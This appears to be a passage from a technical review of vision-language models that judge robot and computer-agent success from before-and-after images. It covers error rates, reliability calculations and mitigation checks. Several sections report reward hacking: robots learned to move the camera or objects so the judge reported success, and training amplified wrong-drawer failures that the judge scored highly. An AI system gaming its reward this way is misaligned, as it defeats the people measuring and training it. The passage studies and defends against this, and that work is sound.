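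The first of these errors raises the question of how much a judge should trust the agent's own account. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of 27 VLM judges, each judge sees the agent's reasoning and actions along with the last five screens. The prompt in *OS-Themis* (2026) tells the judge to use the agent's reasoning only to understand the agent's intent, never as proof. It also lets the judge answer "uncertain" when evidence is missing, which the robot judges could not do.

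A screenshot taken just after a click may show the old page because the new one is still loading. The judge in *EchoPath* (2026) can answer "pending" if the operation still seems to be under way, or "progressed" if, for example, a save dialog has opened but the file has not been saved yet. Without these options, a model that compared the two images correctly would still have to call a slow action a failed one.

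*Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) uses software to draw red boxes around the regions that changed. One model call describes the changes, and a second decides whether the action succeeded. Boxes are likely to be more useful here than in videos, because two screenshots differ only where the screen has changed. However, the second call's prompt labels the description the "absolute ground truth" and tells the model to trust it over the images. If the description omits a change, the second call will probably miss it too. Kim and colleagues saw the same weakness when GPT-5-main followed its own mistaken descriptions.

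*SeekJudge* (2026) introduces a test with about 5,000 labelled steps, of which only about 500 are errors. A judge that misses many of these errors can still score high accuracy, so the paper reports F1 on the error steps instead. The researchers also deliberately kept tasks whose screenshots do not clearly show the outcome, so judges should do better on ordinary tasks.

People also misjudge these tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 apparent successes from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs labelled by people, and found that 8 were failures. In one, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot. The mistake was in reading the goal rather than comparing images. The paper calls the resulting 27% a false-positive rate, which normally means the share of failures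 that were accepted, but it is the share of accepted runs that were failures. With so few runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. Human labels of this quality would limit how accurately anyone could measure a VLM judge.

### Checking edited images

A judge of image editing has to decide whether the editor made the requested change and left everything else alone. In *EditInspector*, Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had three human annotators check each of 783 edited photographs on both points. The annotators judged that 85% of the edits had followed the instruction, though most of these looked different from what they expected. They found significant unintended flaws, such as stray lines or distortions, in 38% of the edits.

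The models, mostly from 2024, approved too many failed edits. Most recognised 30% or fewer of the edits that had not followed the instruction, and GPT-4o did best at 47%. GPT-4o scored 65.7% on judging whether an edit had introduced significant flaws, while five of the other six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and the open-weight developers scored between 49% and 53%.

Yosef and colleagues also had the models list the differences between each original image and its edited version. This task closely resembles the controlled tests, and the models made many of the same errors.

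| Model | Named the main difference | Share of listed differences found | Share of claims matching no listed difference | Reported no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 12% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 38% | 12% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 31% | 8% | 67% | 24% |
| InternVL3 | 26% | 7% | 87% | 3.4% |

People listed six differences per image on average, while the models listed between one and about three. The models missed most of the side effects, which is a serious weakness for a judge that must confirm nothing else changed. Some of the unmatched claims may describe real differences that people left out, so the fourth column probably overstates the hallucinations.

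Yosef and colleagues also recalculated the scores, counting a claim as a match if its only error was confusing the original object with its replacement. The share of unmatched claims fell from 60% to 56% for GPT-4o and from 58% to 52% for Qwen2.5-VL, so roughly one claim in twenty named the right objects but reversed the change. Reversals were a much smaller problem for these models than missed and invented differences.

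Removals were especially hard for the models, as they were in several controlled tests. The models named the main difference least often when the editor had removed something, and they listed more unmatched claims for removals than for additions. But GPT-4o was right about 91% of the removals when asked only whether the edit had followed the instruction. A model seems to confirm that something is gone much more easily when it is told what should have been removed.

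The team's own method describes the edited area at three levels of zoom and uses the instruction to summarise the change. It named the main difference in 75% of cases, but the comparison is biased in its favour. The annotators wrote the reference answers by correcting its captions, so the answers already contained much of its output. Zooming in also helped in Li and Peng's experiments.

These scores are too old to describe current judges. *Evaluating Image Editing with LLMs* (2026) provides newer material for testing them, with 5,120 edits by ten image editors. Twenty experts rated how well each edit matched the request and, separately, how well it preserved the rest of the picture. The separate ratings can show whether a judge misses the requested change or overlooks damage elsewhere.

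### Judges accurate enough to use

A judge can be useful without noticing every change. Liang and colleagues tested judges on 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of the tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. The researchers also kept the top tenth of all attempts as ranked by each judge. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's top tenth, 87% were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection, so GPT-6.1 Sol is accurate enough to filter recordings before a robot is trained on them.

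RoboReward-4B, the smaller of two reward models trained by Lee and colleagues, recognised only 4.4% of the setbacks in the step-by-step test, but 93% of the attempts in the tenth it scored highest were complete. Ranking finished attempts requires only that good ones usually score higher than bad ones, whereas a monitor that has to stop a robot when something goes wrong needs to detect the setback itself.

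In software, *CUA-Gym* (2026) uses a VLM to double-check a program's scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each candidate training task several times. A program checks the results, and a separate VLM judges the final screenshot against a list of criteria. The VLM can catch faults that the program misses, such as a chart with the right values but no axis labels. If the two disagree too much on average, the system sends the task back to correct the program's scoring. A mistake by the VLM therefore leads to another check rather than directly to a false reward.

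Training a robot directly on a judge's scores is harder, because the learning program can exploit the judge's errors, as it did in the assembly task. Lee and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm, giving one reward at the end of each attempt. They compared rewards from a person, from their larger model RoboReward 8B and from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, then tested each trained robot 20 times per task.

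| Source of the rewards | Toy moved onto the towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini's scores helped the robot learn the drawer task somewhat, even though the model sometimes mistook a closed drawer for an open one, but they helped little with the toy task. RoboReward 8B produced large gains on both tasks. On the drawer task, the robot had only two fewer successes with RoboReward 8B than with human rewards, a difference that could easily be chance.

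RoboReward 8B also had the smallest average error on the team's benchmark, at 0.67 points. In simulation, more accurate judges generally produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. Much of the accuracy came from training on examples of failure. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without the failures they had created by changing instructions and cutting videos short, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Its error hardly changed on RoboArena, the part of the benchmark with natural failures from a single type of robot, because the training data still included natural failures from that source. A reward model for other robots and tasks apparently needs training examples of failure from those robots and tasks too.

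## What the error rates imply for a verdict that something changed

A robot that learns by trial and error repeats whatever earned it a reward. If a VLM sets the rewards by comparing photos taken before and after each attempt, the VLM's errors affect what the robot learns.

### What each error does to a reward

Suppose the task is to close a drawer. The robot gets 1 point if the judge reports that the drawer closed, −1 if it reports that the drawer opened, and 0 if it reports no change.

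| Error | What the robot did | What the judge reports | Reward deserved | Reward given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed change | Closed the drawer | No change | 1 | 0 |
| Hallucinated change | Never touched the drawer | Drawer closed | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed order | Pulled the drawer open | Drawer closed | −1 | 1 |
| Viewpoint error | Moved only the camera | Drawer closed | 0 | 1 |

Lee and colleagues point out that rewarding failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour, while withholding rewards from successes weakens the learning signal.

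Reversed verdicts can reward a robot for pointless actions. On real robots, GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 35.5% of setbacks from pairs of frames and reported the rest as progress, and it reported 8% of advances as setbacks. Suppose the task is to close a drawer, and the robot gains a point for each verdict of progress and loses one for each verdict of a setback. Opening the drawer then earns 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points on average, and closing it earns 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84. A robot that kept opening and closing the drawer would collect about 1.13 points per cycle while making no net progress.

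A robot that carries the camera can easily exploit viewpoint errors. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots trained from scratch on 40 tasks with a model's progress scores as the only reward. When GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro gave the scores, the robots often earned high scores without doing the task. The models sometimes scored a hidden object as a lifted one, and the robots learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that the model reported success.

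The team reviewed by hand 100 attempts spread over several judges. Hallucinated success was the main error in 42% of failures with GPT-5 and 9% of failures with SOLE-R1, the team's own judge. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as a latch releasing (34%), which left the robot with too little reward to learn from.

### How far to trust "changed" and "unchanged"

The chance that a verdict is right depends on how often things change, as well as on the judge. Let *c* be the share of pairs that contain a change, *r* the share of those on which the judge reports any change, and *f* the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule then gives

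P(change, given "changed") = *cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

P(change, given "unchanged") = *c*(1 − *r*) / (*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)).

In DiffSpot, the web-page test by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 40.7% and a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. If it judged 1,000 image pairs at those rates, and 100 of them contained a change, it would report a change in about 41 of the 100 and about 14 of the other 900. About 41 of its 55 "changed" verdicts would be right, or 74%. Of its 945 "unchanged" verdicts, about 59 would be wrong, or 6.3%.

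| Pairs that contain a change | "Changed" verdicts that are right | "Unchanged" verdicts that hide a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | at least 20% | at most 0.6% |
| 10% | at least 74% | at most 6.3% |
| 50% | at least 96% | at most 38% |

These are bounds because DiffSpot's recall counts only correctly named changes, while its false-alarm rate counts any report of a change. The true *r* is therefore at least 40.7%. A higher *r* makes both "changed" and "unchanged" verdicts more reliable.

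A reward usually depends on which change took place, and the 74% is an upper limit for that question. Any reports that raise *r* above 40.7% name the wrong change, so they add "changed" verdicts but no correct descriptions.

The bounds also treat the false-alarm rate as exact, although it is estimated from eight false alarms in 500 pairs. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 3.1%, and at 3.1% the 74% bound falls to 59%. Small differences in this rate affect the bound more than similar differences in recall. Kimi K2.5's recall was only about four points lower than Gemini's, but its false-alarm rate was 12.8%, which lowers the bound from 74% to 24%.

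The first row of the table resembles the start of training, when a robot might succeed once in 100 attempts. At these error rates, false rewards could outnumber deserved ones by almost four to one. The verdicts become more trustworthy as the robot gets better at the intended task.

### Fifty failures in a row

If a judge wrongly rewards 1.6% of failures and its errors are independent, a robot that fails 50 times has a 55% chance (1 − 0.984⁵⁰) of getting at least one false reward. Training takes far more attempts. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 5,040 for each training run. If all of them failed, the same error rate would produce about 81 false rewards.

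Random false rewards need not ruin the training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a method that judges several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper shows that the average advantage of a good attempt over a bad one is

*J* / σ, where *J* = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Learning goes in the right direction if *J* is above zero and reverses if it is below. A judge that rewarded 40.7% of successes and 1.6% of failures would have a *J* of 0.391. For a robot that succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the advantage would be about 1.7, compared with 3.3 for a perfect judge. The robot would still learn the task, but from a signal about half as strong.

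Researchers disagree about which kind of error does more harm. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false rewards are worse than missing ones, and their experiments in computer games supported this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested random errors in the rewards of a model trained against unit tests, which check whether a program works. The model's best score was 0.878 when 50% of wrong answers were rewarded and 5% of right ones were not, and 0.896 when 5% of wrong answers were rewarded and 50% of right ones were not. With both rates at 50%, it was 0.781. The paper concludes that the difference between the first two settings does not show that either kind of error is generally preferable, and it used essentially one run for each.

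A camera judge's errors are less likely to be random, because they depend on what is in the picture. Zhang and colleagues ran their models with randomness turned off, so Gemini's 1.6% is the share of pages that triggered a false alarm, not the chance of one each time the model looks at the same page. If each scene either always triggers a false alarm or never does, a robot that fails 50 times in one scene has a 1.6% chance of getting 50 false rewards and a 98.4% chance of getting none. The average is still 0.8, but 50 rewards for the same action would teach the robot to repeat it.

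### Errors that training amplifies

Luo and colleagues showed this with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a model built to score robot videos, gave an average reward of 0.64 to successful attempts and 0.61 to failed attempts that opened the upper drawer. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most other failures achieved little and scored about 0.18.

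Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but it also raised the share of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the simulator itself rewarded completed tasks, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, a change that could be due to chance. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 8.3% of trials before training with Robometer to 24.2% after it.

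The explanation lies in what the wrong-drawer attempts replace. If training maximises reward but penalises departures from the robot's original behaviour, the best new behaviour follows

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of attempt becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average of the attempts it competes with. Opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 against an average of 0.32, so it spread, even though it scored slightly less than success.

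The usual checks would not have caught this, because success rose during training and, before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. On another set of attempts, Robometer's test for success accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures. *J* for this kind of failure is therefore 0.73 − 0.89 = −0.16, though it may be different for failures in general.

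*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar pattern in training with imperfect tests of computer programs. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common on average, but in one run almost half the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. A person or a simulator labels the robot's initial attempts, the judge scores them, and the check compares the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. The check correctly predicted whether training would amplify these failures in all nine of the team's studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training began. In one stacking task, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts after the check predicted an increase. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, but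 it covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to label.

### Why camera footage may produce more false alarms

The two images in each of DiffSpot's unchanged pairs are identical to the pixel, but two photographs of an untouched drawer hardly ever are, because the sensor adds noise, the light varies, and the robot's arm rarely stops in exactly the same place. The judge could mistake any of these differences for a real change, so its error rate on unchanged scenes is probably higher than 1.6% for camera footage.

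No test has measured Gemini 3.1 Pro's false-alarm rate on such footage. If that rate were 10% and recall stayed the same, the bound on the share of "changed" verdicts that are correct would fall from 74% to 31% when one pair in ten contains a change. The chance of at least one false reward in 50 independent failures would also rise, from 55% to over 99%.

### Larger changes and repeated looks

These figures may be too pessimistic for a closing drawer, which changes the picture far more than a slightly rounder corner does. Gemini found 87.0% of the DiffSpot edits that spread items differently along a row. With that recall, if half the pairs contained a change, at most 12% of "unchanged" verdicts would be wrong, instead of 38%. Naming the drawer in the question also narrows the area the judge has to check.

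The objection holds for many missed changes, but a large change does not guarantee a correct verdict. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-4-31B label images of a simulated robot scene, given one example of each answer. It recognised 90.1% of the open drawers, but the published figures imply that it also called about 33% of the closed ones open. When asked whether the window was fully open, it was right 59.0% of the time, less than the 63.9% it would have scored by always answering no. Larger changes also don't reduce false alarms, which occur when nothing has changed.

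A system can give fewer false rewards by requiring stronger evidence. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if its judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this produced substantially fewer false successes than taking the judge's direct answer. A stricter threshold can also reject more real successes.

Another option is to have the judge compare three separate pairs of photographs from each attempt, and to reward the robot only if at least two verdicts are "changed". If the judge had Gemini's DiffSpot rates and its errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 1.6% to 0.08%, and recall only from 40.7% to 36.2%. The chance of at least one false reward in 50 failed attempts would drop from 55% to about 4%. But the extra pairs wouldn't help if the camera angle made the drawer look closed in all three.

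### Tracking the stage of the task

Parac and colleagues combine verdicts over time with knowledge of what is possible. Their method uses a reward machine, which is a list of task stages with rules for moving between them. A VLM describes each image, and the program maintains a probability for each stage instead of accepting every description as correct.

In the worked example, an agent must move through a grid of 64 cells to reach a red object. Six of the cells each contain a red, green or blue circle or triangle. The VLM checks for each colour and shape separately. It detects 90% of the features that are present and wrongly reports 5% of those that are absent.

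Suppose that it reports "red" but no shape. This is implausible, because every object has both. The program compares two explanations:

- The agent is on an empty cell, "red" is a false alarm, and the other four answers are correct: 58/64 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.037.
- The agent is on one of the two red objects, and the VLM has missed its shape: 2/64 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.002.

Other explanations barely affect the result. After dividing by the total, the program assigns a 94% probability to the agent not having reached a red object. The reward follows the change in belief, so the agent gets about 0.06 instead of the full reward of 1 it would get if the program treated the report as correct.

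If the VLM reports both "red" and "circle", the cell can be empty only when both reports are false alarms. The belief that the agent has reached a red object rises to 84%, and so does its share of the reward.

In the robot scene, the rules include physical facts, such as the fact that a locked drawer cannot open. An agent that had to open the drawer and the window succeeded in 98% of attempts with this method and 59% when the program treated every label as correct. When it had to close and lock both, it succeeded in only 53%, compared with 97% when the labels were perfect. A different learning algorithm reached 92% on that task with the same kind of VLM-based reward, so the labels were not the only cause of failure.

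The method needs the VLM's true-positive and false-positive rates, which Parac and colleagues estimated from labelled recordings. In a test on the grid with 5% of labels flipped at random, success fell from 52% to zero when the assumed error rate was twice the true one. The calculation also treats errors at different moments as independent. A closed drawer that looks open from one angle for ten frames therefore counts as ten pieces of evidence, and the estimate can settle on the wrong stage.

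### Control pairs to use before relying on a judge

Developers can look for these errors before they use a judge, with photographs from the robot's own camera. For the drawer task, they would need at least these six kinds of pair, along with ordinary successes to measure recall:

| Control pair | How to make it | Correct verdict | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Take two photographs without touching anything | No change | Hallucinated change |
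| Camera moved only | Move the camera between the photographs | No change to the scene | Viewpoint error |
| Irrelevant change | Close a different drawer | The named drawer did not close | Reward for the wrong object |
| Partial change | Stop the drawer a few centimetres short | Moved, but not closed | Reward for unfinished work |
| Undone change | Start from a closed drawer and pull it open again | The drawer opened | Setback taken for progress |
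| Swapped order | Exchange the photographs of a success, along with their labels | The drawer opened | Order bias |

The unchanged pair should be two separate photographs, because two copies of one file would repeat DiffSpot's limitation. For the undone change, developers can also play part of a recording backwards, as Schroeder and colleagues did to create training examples of lost progress. Cutting a recording short gives a partial change. Huang and colleagues found that older judges, which measured how closely a recording matched an instruction, still gave high scores to reversed and shortened recordings.

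A simulator can be used to fix the problem of irrelevant changes as well as to test for it. Luo and colleagues returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, re-rendered the images and had Robometer score them. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then got no credit for it, and training no longer made this failure significantly more common. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

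Developers should report the error rate for each kind of pair separately, since a judge can do well on average and still reward one kind of failure every time. They also need enough pairs, because a judge that raises no false alarms on 20 unchanged pairs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 unchanged pairs with no false alarms.
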